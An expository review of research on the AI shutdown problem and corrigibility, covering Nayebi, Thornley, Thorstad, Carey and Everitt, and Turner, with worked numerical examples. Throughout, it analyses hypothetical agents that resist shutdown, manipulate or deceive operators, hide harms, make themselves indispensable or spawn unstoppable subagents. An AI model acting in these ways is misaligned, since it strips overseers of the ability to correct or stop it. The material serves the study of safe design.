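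As in the original off-switch game, a refusal takes effect automatically, so the proof shows that the assistant has a reason to wait for an answer but doesn't settle whether it meets the shutdown incentive criterion. Unlike in the original game, this reason doesn't depend on what the assistant believes about the human's preferences.

The low-impact term could also reduce the assistant's usefulness more than it seems to. Any measurable side effect outweighs all the reward from the task, so if the measures include electricity use, a delivery robot has no reason to leave the depot. Nayebi suggests ignoring changes below a set margin. The assistant's usefulness then depends mainly on that margin and on the choice of measures. The theorem specifies neither, so the designer has to choose both.

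#### The error bounds

Nobody will specify the five terms perfectly, so Nayebi also bounds what happens when the assistant learns them. Suppose that its learned score is never wrong by more than e, and that its policy falls short of the best one by at most d. The probability that it acts without approval, lies or has a side effect is then at most C(d + 4e), where

C = 1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3

and the three Δs measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the three conditions.

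For example, suppose B = 12 and c = 0.1, with weights of 2,000, 1,500, 1,010, 1,000 and 1. The margins are 956, 996 and 76, and C is about 0.015. If the assistant plans perfectly and its learned score is never off by more than 1, the probability of failure is at most 6%. But the total score can range over about 8,500 points, so an error of 1 is very small. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because a learned score with the same relative accuracy would have ten times the error.

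The extension to many rounds is much more restrictive. It requires each margin to exceed

2 · B_max · γ/(1 − γ),

where B_max is the sum of the four safety weights and Bα5, and γ is the discount factor, the value the assistant puts on the next round relative to the present one. The condition ensures that nothing in later rounds could make it worthwhile to break a rule now. But B_max is more than four times α4, and the third margin is always less than α4. It follows that γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, and so γ must be below 1/9. With the weights above, γ would have to be below 0.007. The guarantee therefore covers only assistants that care almost entirely about the present round.

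A low γ weakens the error bound over many rounds. The bound sums 1/γ raised to each round's number, because a shortfall in a late, heavily discounted round barely lowers the assistant's total score. With γ just under 1/9, ten rounds multiply the bound by more than 400 million. An assistant that maximises the true score exactly never fails, but the theorem guarantees very little beyond the first few rounds for one that has learned the score approximately.

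Shutdown ability over many rounds depends on how the game defines launching a subagent. In the proof, every new subagent inherits the five terms, so the assistant cannot launch the unstoppable helper. The fenced worker's developers dealt with the helper the same way, although here the worker also has safety terms of its own. Without this rule, the assistant could count as shut down while a subagent kept running, because the single-round game's definition of shutdown covers only the assistant itself.

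The extended version calls the framework "implementable" and proposes ways to estimate each term for current language models, such as using the probability of a stop token to estimate deference and tests of factual accuracy to estimate truthfulness. The workshop version is more cautious and says that the results are not a ready-to-use solution for today's models.

#### Checking an agent that someone has altered

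An attacker might overwrite the five terms, and Nayebi proves that no general method can tell whether an altered agent would ever break the rules. The proof uses Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it eventually stops running. Given any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and breaks the rules if and only if P finishes. A method that could always tell whether such agents break the rules could also tell whether any given P finishes, which is impossible.

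The result applies to a method that has to work for every possible agent. An inspector may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, especially if its developers designed it to make such a proof easier. Nayebi also shows that the problem becomes tractable if the inspector asks only about a fixed number of steps, and that the developer could prove the answer without revealing the agent's weights. However, an agent that first misbehaves after those steps would still pass. In practice, an inspector who samples runs could also easily miss a violation that occurs in one run in a billion.

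### The designs compared

The table uses two readings of the optimisation incentive. The "strict" reading requires the agent to match the best possible score on U_N, while the "floor" reading requires it to score at least as well as the best stoppable policy. The entries assume the agent receives the instruction clearly and can't influence it. The table also includes Holtman's layer, which adds a penalty to utility indifference.

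| Design | Shutdown incentive | Shutdown ability | Optimisation incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large fixed reward for stopping | Yes | Yes in the helper example | No, if the agent can stop unprompted |
| Utility indifference | Yes | No | Strict |
| Holtman's layer | Yes | Only for what the shutdown utility counts | Strict, apart from the penalty |
| Causal indifference | Yes | Yes, if k is large enough for every error in U_N | Floor, for U_N under do(H=1) |
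| Hudson's transformation | Yes, through the bonus for accepting | No | Strict, until the first update |
| Hudson's version for subagents | Yes, through the same bonus | Yes, if the list of forbidden actions is complete | Floor |
| Nayebi's ranked terms | Replaced by a reason to wait for approval | Yes, if every subagent inherits the terms | Only for approved actions without side effects |

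## When the agent can influence the instruction

The comparison above assumes that the agent cannot affect what people tell it, but most real agents can. Once D1 can change H, an agent may meet all three criteria and still leave the human worse off than if it had shut down at the start.

### All three criteria met, and a loss for the human

In an example from Carey and Everitt, an AI system chooses whether to manipulate its operator, and later whether to stop. The operator is equally likely to want it to stop or to continue. If the system leaves the operator alone, the operator asks for what they want. If it manipulates an operator who wants it to stop, the operator fails to ask it to stop half the time. When the instruction is "carry on", the system earns 1 for continuing, plus a small bonus if it manipulated the operator. When the instruction is "stop", it loses 1 by continuing.

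The bonus could be as ordinary as the higher ratings a chatbot may get for flattering people, regardless of how this affects their decision to stop.

| Operator, after manipulation | Probability | Instruction | Human utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants it to continue | 1/2 | Carry on | 1.5 |
| Wants it to stop and asks | 1/4 | Stop | 0 |
| Wants it to stop but doesn't ask | 1/4 | Carry on | −4 |

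Expected human utility is 0.75 − 1 = −1/4. Without the manipulation it would be 0.75, and shutting down at once would give 0. Carey and Everitt state the −4 and the total of −1/4, which together imply the 1.5. (The payoff formula printed with the example gives −1 in that row, which fits neither the total nor an operator who wants the system to continue.)

Agents built with utility indifference or causal indifference manipulate the operator here, however small the bonus. Those designs remove the incentive to manipulate in order to change the instruction, but they leave the bonus in place with nothing to offset it. The agents still meet all three criteria, because they prefer to stop when the operator says so, can always stop, and earn the most they can when the operator says to carry on. All the harm comes from requests the operator never made.

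### Thornley's three theorems

The manipulation in that example was a side effect. An ordinary agent may also want a particular instruction, and Thornley proved three theorems about when it will act to get it. The theorems don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so they cover more agents than the earlier results of Soares and colleagues.

#### A preference about the button leads to action

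In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. For example, the probability of a press might be 0.2 if the agent does nothing, 0.05 if it tries to prevent one and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. The choice affects only these probabilities, so manipulating the button takes nothing away from the agent's other work. A "lottery" below is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. Thornley assumes six conditions:

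- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead, predicts what it would do next in each case, and evaluates its present options accordingly.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, as long as everything else is the same.
- It doesn't care about moving probability between lotteries it is indifferent between.
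- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the future it expects without one, and to cause the press if it prefers the future it expects after one. The proof treats each option as a mixture of those two futures. Preventing the press puts the most probability on the unpressed future, so an agent that prefers that future ranks this option first, by the last condition. The other conditions ensure that the value of each future doesn't depend on which option led to it.

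Thornley looks for a solution by considering which of the conditions an agent could violate. An agent that can't think one step ahead would be useless, and one that doesn't want a better chance of getting what it prefers would hardly be sensible. Giving up transitivity doesn't obviously help. Utility indifference violates the condition about other available options, because its compensating term varies with the situation. Designers could also train the agent to dislike manipulating the button, which would violate the third condition.

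#### Useful agents usually have such a preference

The First Theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows that an agent can rarely lack such a preference if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between X and Y, and its preferences are transitive and don't depend on the other options. If it prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y.

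Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must therefore prefer four in a short run to two in a long run. So each long run can tie with at most one short run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most six can be ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

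Real agents may not have such neat preferences, but the more finely an agent distinguishes between runs of the same length, the fewer ties it can have between runs of different lengths. It will then often have a reason to influence the button. Thornley and colleagues' training method avoids this by giving up completeness. The First Theorem doesn't require completeness, but it applies only when the agent prefers one outcome to the other, and their agents are meant to have no preference between runs of different lengths.

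#### Patience and willingness to be shut down

Manipulating a button usually takes time or resources. The delivery robot had to give up five parcels to barricade the control room. The Third Theorem addresses the hope that agents would leave the button alone for that reason.

Thornley assigns a utility to each time step, according to how far the agent achieves its goals in that step. An agent is patient about a given trade if it would accept e less now for ke more later, and would refuse e more now if that meant le less later. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences that don't depend on the other options. It also assumes that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and when the button is pressed. For every trade about which the agent is patient, at least one of two things is then true:

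- It prefers a run with e less now and ke more later to a run that ends in shutdown before the later step.
- It prefers the run that ends in shutdown to one with e more now and le less later.

The proof compares the original run with the same run cut short by a press. If the agent likes the original run at least as much as the shortened one, it prefers the run with the delayed gain to the shortened one, so it would give up e to avoid shutdown. If it prefers the shortened run to the original, it also prefers the shortened run to one with an extra e now and a loss later, so it would forgo e to be shut down.

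In Thornley's example, an agent prefers discovering 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down immediately and shutting down after a step in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers discovering nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 facts now and then shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts to keep running.

The size of the sacrifice depends on w, the value the agent places on a fact at the next step relative to one now.

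| w | Most facts it would give up now to stay on and discover 101 | Fewest facts at the next step for which it would give up 10 now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 12 |
| 1 | 100 | 11 |

An agent with w = 0.1 would sacrifice little to avoid shutdown, but it would also turn down most worthwhile investments. Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach, with the drawback that a more patient agent would give up more to control the button. The approach works only if people ensure that manipulating the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

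An aversion to manipulating the button may be too narrow. An agent trained not to block the button could still mislead the people who press it, build a decoy, or get another agent to block it. Designers could train against each of these and still not know whether the agent had learned the general rule or a list of forbidden methods. The aversion may also be too weak, holding throughout training but failing when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. Patient agents are the most willing to make sacrifices, and acting against an aversion may be one such sacrifice.

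The theorems are about preferences, so they don't show how often an agent will get a chance to trade 50 facts for a longer run. Thornley therefore writes that they "suggest" useful agents will often manipulate the button. How often an agent will do so depends on what it can reach and how well people have protected the button.

### Whether a request changes the agent's preference

Thorstad objects that nobody has yet asked the agent in the First Theorem to shut down. An agent might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once somebody asks, just as his dog gives up what it has found when he asks. He therefore adds a step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

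One way a shutdown request could make a difference is by changing the agent's beliefs, because people are more likely to ask when continuing is dangerous. Suppose continuing is normally worth 10 to the agent, but has one chance in 100,000 of causing a catastrophe worth −100,000. Continuing is then worth about 9. If a request is a thousand times as likely when a catastrophe is coming, the probability of catastrophe rises to about 1% after a request, and continuing is worth about −980. The agent now prefers the future in which the shutdown button is pressed. All six of Thornley's conditions may still hold, but the First Theorem now implies that the agent will try to bring about its own shutdown.

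An agent that respects people's wishes might not care whether it has interfered with the button if nobody has made a request. Once somebody has made one, interfering means defying that person, so the agent would no longer meet the third condition and the theorem would not apply to it.

Both effects in Thorstad's reply depend on the agent giving enough weight to human interests or wishes, and the change in beliefs also depends on it treating the request as informative. The calculation counts the catastrophe as −100,000 in the agent's own objective. If the agent counts only parcels, and a catastrophe just means delivering none, continuing is still worth about 9.9 after the request. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that catastrophic AI would be hard to shut down must instead assume that the agent will be badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it, even when they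 state it emphatically. Thorstad points out that Thornley argues only that it is difficult to make agents that always do what people want. An agent could often fail to do what people want and still heed a warning about a catastrophe.

I think Thorstad is right about the burden of proof for catastrophe, but the reply covers only part of the shutdown problem. Many shutdown requests are not emphatic warnings. An operator who stops a delivery robot at noon to check a wheel gives it little reason to change its beliefs. The reply also assumes that somebody has already made a request, but an agent can act earlier to prevent one. The robot barricades the control room in the morning, and the system in the first example manipulates its operator before the operator has said anything. An agent that cared about people's wishes might refrain from this too, but it would do so because of that existing concern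 rather than because of a request.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt approach the problem from the human's side. They ask what has to be true of the agent and the human together for the human not to lose by having the agent. Their answer, which they call shutdown instructability, has three conditions:

1. Obedience, as before: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1.
2. Vigilance: given what they know, the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue is expected to be worse than stopping it. The agent must behave so that this holds with probability one.
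3. Caution: E[U if S=0] ≥ 0, so stopping the agent is not expected to leave the human below the neutral level.

Zero utility can be set at whatever level the human requires, since adding a constant to U changes nothing else. A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary. For example, a human who always asks is vigilant even if they know nothing about the agent. Better information lets them ask less often while staying vigilant.

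Caution is needed because an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose a bot has taken over a person's medical records, so that the person's utility is −5 if it continues and −6 if it is stopped. A vigilant person would let it continue, and an obedient bot would continue, but the person would be worse off than if they had never used it.

#### Why the human doesn't lose on average

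Carey and Everitt prove that these conditions give non-negative expected human utility. In outline:

1. Take any situation the human may observe. If they ask for shutdown, obedience means that the agent stops, so they get exactly what stopping gives them.
2. If they don't ask, vigilance means that continuing is expected to be at least as good for them as stopping.
3. In every situation, then, they do at least as well as if the agent had stopped. Averaging over the situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U if S=0].
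4. Caution makes the right-hand side at least 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

For example, suppose a chat bot's user can tell how a conversation is going, and stopping is always worth 0.

| What the user sees | Probability | Value of continuing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful conversation | 0.5 | 4 |
| Dull conversation | 0.3 | −1 |
| Harmful conversation | 0.2 | −15 |

A vigilant user stops the dull and harmful conversations and gets 2 on average. If the bot disguises harmful conversations as useful ones, a user who continues whenever the conversation looks useful gets 2 − 3 = −1 on average. That user is not vigilant in the formal sense, because with this bot, conversations that look useful are worth −1/0.7, or about −1.4, on average. The definition of vigilance depends on the agent's actual policy, so a vigilant user would have to stop this bot every time.

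#### What the conditions permit

If the user loses only 5 from a harmful conversation, a conversation that looks useful is worth about 1.4 on average, so a user who carries on counts as vigilant even though the bot is hiding the harm. The bot is also obedient and cautious, but the user averages 1 instead of the 2 that honesty would give. Carey and Everitt hold that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by deceiving people or withholding information. That is true only if the deception would make continuing worse on average than stopping, given what the human knows.

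They do accept that other manipulation is possible. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate somebody into being vigilant. In each case it has to do enough good to make up for the harm, or a vigilant human would ask it to stop.

Caution also depends on the average outcome. If stopping gives the human a utility of +1 nine times in ten and −9 the tenth time, the expected value is 0 and the agent counts as cautious. A designer who cares about the tenth case would need a stricter condition, such as caution in every situation the human might observe.

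The three conditions don't require the agent to do useful work. An agent that always shuts down immediately will satisfy all three if stopping is harmless, so a designer still needs the optimisation incentive. The conditions also apply to an agent together with a particular human, so the same bot may be instructable with an attentive user but not with a tired one.

### Stopping at the right time without listening

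Vigilance requires constant supervision, which isn't always practical. An alternative is an agent that works out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if it shuts down with certainty in every situation where continuing would be worse for the human than stopping. The definition doesn't require the agent to follow the instruction. Together with caution, shutdown alignment also gives non-negative expected utility, because the agent's judgement replaces steps 1 and 2 in the proof.

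Their chat bot example shows how far this can be from obedience. In a simple version, half the users gain 1 if the conversation continues and the other half lose 1. One policy leaves users alone and does what they ask, which is worth 1/2 on average. Another manipulates them into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It therefore stops for exactly the users who dislike the conversation, and is also worth 1/2. Yet under do(H=0) it never stops, so its obedience is 0. A tester who looked only at whether users were better off would find no difference between the two policies.

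Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned. The reverse holds, in a weaker form, for a cautious agent under three further assumptions: the agent doesn't always shut down, its decision reliably determines whether shutdown happens, and it is uncertain about the human's values. This uncertainty means that if the human asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, the agent can't rule out that stopping would be better. An aligned agent in that position has to let the human give an accurate instruction and then follow it. The result is weaker because it ensures obedience only on distribution, for instructions the human would actually give.

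*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves the related result that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent. Its design achieves both, but only by assuming that the human is sufficiently vigilant.

### When people change their minds

The proof that the human doesn't lose assumes obedience only to instructions that the human actually gives. Obedience is also required under do(H=0) because people may change their minds. Alexander Turner had proposed non-obstruction as a reason for wanting corrigible agents, meaning that the agent should not stand in people's way if they come to want something different. Michael Dennis suggested in reply that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt turned both ideas into a theorem.

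They represent a change of mind as two interventions. One replaces the human's utility function, and the other replaces the rule by which the human gives instructions. The agent's policy stays the same. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each of them, the human expects at least as much from the policy as from shutdown:

E[U] ≥ E[U if S=0].

According to Theorem 14, obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction if one considers only changes that preserve vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant afterwards in every case where they were vigilant before.

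One direction of the theorem follows from the earlier proof. Obedience still holds after any such change to the human, because do(H=0) sets the instruction regardless of the rule the human would have used, and the human's utility comes after shutdown in the causal order. Vigilance still holds because the theorem considers only changes that preserve it. Steps 1 to 3 then apply to the changed human.

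For the other direction, suppose the agent would disobey in one situation, even one where the human would never have asked it to stop. Carey and Everitt construct a human who does ask in that situation and who loses α whenever the agent disobeys. If the agent then disobeys with probability one in a thousand, an α of one million lowers expected utility by 1,000, and a larger α lowers it further. A large enough α therefore makes the human worse off than if the agent had shut down. If the agent leaves the human less than fully vigilant, a similar construction assigns a large loss to the cases where the human should have asked for shutdown and the agent carried on.

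The conditions allow no failures, however rare, because the theorem covers every change of values that preserves vigilance, including changes that attach an enormous loss to a single failure. A designer who expects only moderate changes could tolerate a small probability of disobedience, but would lose the general guarantee.

The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance matters because many ordinary changes undermine it. Someone who always enjoyed the chat bot never needed to ask it to stop, so they counted as vigilant without paying attention. If they come to dislike it and don't notice what it is doing to them, they are no longer vigilant, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them. The theorem also doesn't require caution, so an agent that has made itself indispensable can still count as non-obstructive.

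Shutdown alignment gives less protection. Suppose a bot uses a user's history to decide whether to stop, and the histories have been accurate so far. A user who used to enjoy the conversations now loses 1 from each and tells the bot to stop. She is still vigilant, but the bot follows her history and carries on. Carey and Everitt make the same point with the bot that inverts instructions. If users come to care only about being obeyed, that bot's expected value to them falls to −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

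### A value learner that relies on its model of the human

Carey and Everitt use another example to test CIRL, whose agents learn the human's utility while maximising it. An operator is equally likely to want option 0, 1 or 2, where 0 means shutdown. The operator gains 1 if the agent continues with the option the operator wants, loses 1 if it continues with the wrong one, and gets 0 if it shuts down. Manipulating the operator distorts the request in a regular way that depends on which of two types the operator is.

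| What the operator wants | Request without manipulation | Type A after manipulation | Type B after manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (shutdown) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent leaves the operator alone and does as they ask, the operator's average utility is 2/3 for either type, because two of the three wishes are worth 1 and the third is worth 0. Manipulation adds a bonus, which here counts as part of the operator's utility. An agent that believes the operator is type A therefore manipulates them and decodes the request. If the operator is type A, they get slightly more than 2/3 on average. If the operator is type B, the agent decodes every request wrongly. It continues with an unwanted option in two cases and shuts down in the third, so the operator gets about −2/3 on average.

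How confident the agent must be before it manipulates depends on the bonus. If manipulation adds 0.1 whenever the agent continues, the agent manipulates only if it is more than 95% sure of the operator's type. The operator then gets about 0.73 if the agent is right and −0.6 if it is wrong. Carey and Everitt state that the agent manipulates whichever type it thinks more likely, and that a wrong guess gives the operator −2/3. The first claim requires the full unit of bonus in their printed formula, but with that bonus a wrong guess gives the operator 0. The example still works with a small bonus and a confident agent.

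The agent has the right goal and chooses reasonably given its beliefs, but it has no protection against being wrong about how people respond to it. The honest policy doesn't depend on such beliefs, since it gives 2/3 with both types. The two types differ only in how the human gives instructions, so in the terms of Theorem 14, moving from one to the other changes human behaviour, and the manipulating policy is obstructive.

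### Control as a constraint

Since none of the earlier designs guarantees shutdown instructability without strong assumptions, Carey and Everitt propose building it in directly. The agent maximises an ordinary reward R over the policies that satisfy

- P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1,
- P(the human is vigilant) = 1, and
- E[U if S=0] ≥ 0.

If any policy meets these constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable one, since it considers no others. In the first example, where the bonus is small, the agent would leave the operator alone and obey, giving the human an expected utility of 0.75. It would not manipulate the operator and then obey, because some operators who should ask for shutdown would then fail to ask. The reward R also gives the agent a reason to work, which the three conditions alone did not. If the bonus were large enough, however, the agent would do better to manipulate the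 operator and always stop, which meets all three constraints but gives the human a utility of 0.

Vigilance and caution are difficult to apply because both are defined in terms of U, the human's true utility. To check whether a human ought to have asked for shutdown, the agent must know what its continued operation would be worth to that human. But people want an off switch because the designer may have got U wrong. A designer who could supply the correct U could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for an off switch.

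An error in U would also disable the constraint without anybody noticing. Suppose the designer's version of U leaves out the harm some conversations cause. By that standard, continuing is never worse than stopping, so every user counts as vigilant whatever the bot tells them. The bot would then formally satisfy the constraint while hiding the harm.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and treat the algorithm as a target for methods that need less knowledge of U. Developers could support vigilance by training AI advisers to debate a plan's merits, training the agent to explain the plan's consequences, or using interpretability tools to detect lies. They could support caution by penalising large or irreversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but the agent still needs a workable concept of shutdown. None of these methods is likely to make vigilance certain, and Carey and Everitt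 don't specify how close to certain it must be.

### What Turner's incoherence result proves

Constraints restrict what the agent may do, regardless of what it would gain without them. Designers might prefer to build corrigibility into the reward itself by choosing how much each outcome is worth. Turner examined one version of this approach in *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* "VNM" refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms describe preferences that an expected-utility maximiser could have.

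The agent moves among three places, A, B and C, for ten time steps, and receives a reward only for where it ends up. At the first step it can disable correction and then go anywhere. Otherwise people correct it, and it must follow a new policy that ends in a place they chose. Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

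Suppose first that the reward depends only on the place. Allowing a correction to C gives the agent R(C), whereas disabling correction lets it choose the highest of R(A), R(B) and R(C). Since C is one of those choices, allowing the correction is never strictly better, and it ties only when no place has a higher reward than C. The agent can therefore be weakly corrigible to all three corrections only if all three places have the same reward, in which case it has no reason to choose one action over another.

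Suppose the reward also depends on whether people have corrected the agent. If every corrected ending is worth 10 and every uncorrected one 5, the agent strictly prefers to allow any correction. But if people would normally leave it alone, and it can manipulate them into correcting it, the same reward gives it an incentive to do so, because it gains 5.

In this environment, therefore, no fixed reward for final states can make the agent strictly prefer to allow every correction without also giving it a reason to cause corrections that people wouldn't otherwise make. A corrigible agent's choice has to depend on what people were going to do, but a fixed reward ranks the final states in the same order regardless.

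The proof doesn't cover rewards that depend on the whole course of events. A reader pointed out that such a reward can distinguish an agent that disabled its correction from one that didn't, even if both end in the same state. Turner had considered penalising the disabling action directly, but regarded this as more of a "hacky prohibition" than a deep solution. The reader replied that the result might show that such prohibitions are necessary. These prohibitions would have the weaknesses that Thornley found in a trained aversion to manipulating the shutdown button.

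Another reader suggested a compensating reward like Holtman's, so that the agent would gain nothing by manipulating people. Turner replied that manipulation would still be among the optimal choices, so the agent would not be strictly corrigible. Turner thought rewards that change with the environment were more promising, such as a penalty for changing what the agent can achieve, relative to what it could achieve by doing nothing. If people would shut the agent down by default, this penalty discourages it from preventing the shutdown, and if they wouldn't, the penalty doesn't encourage it to seek shutdown. But the penalty works only in a narrow range of situations, and Turner does not present it as a solution.

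In May 2023, Turner added a note saying that the post's narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that real policies are not optimal, and that training rewards mostly adjust a network's behaviour and do not become its goals. This objection has less force against Thornley's theorems, which concern the preferences of an already trained agent and don't assume that it adopted its training reward as a goal.
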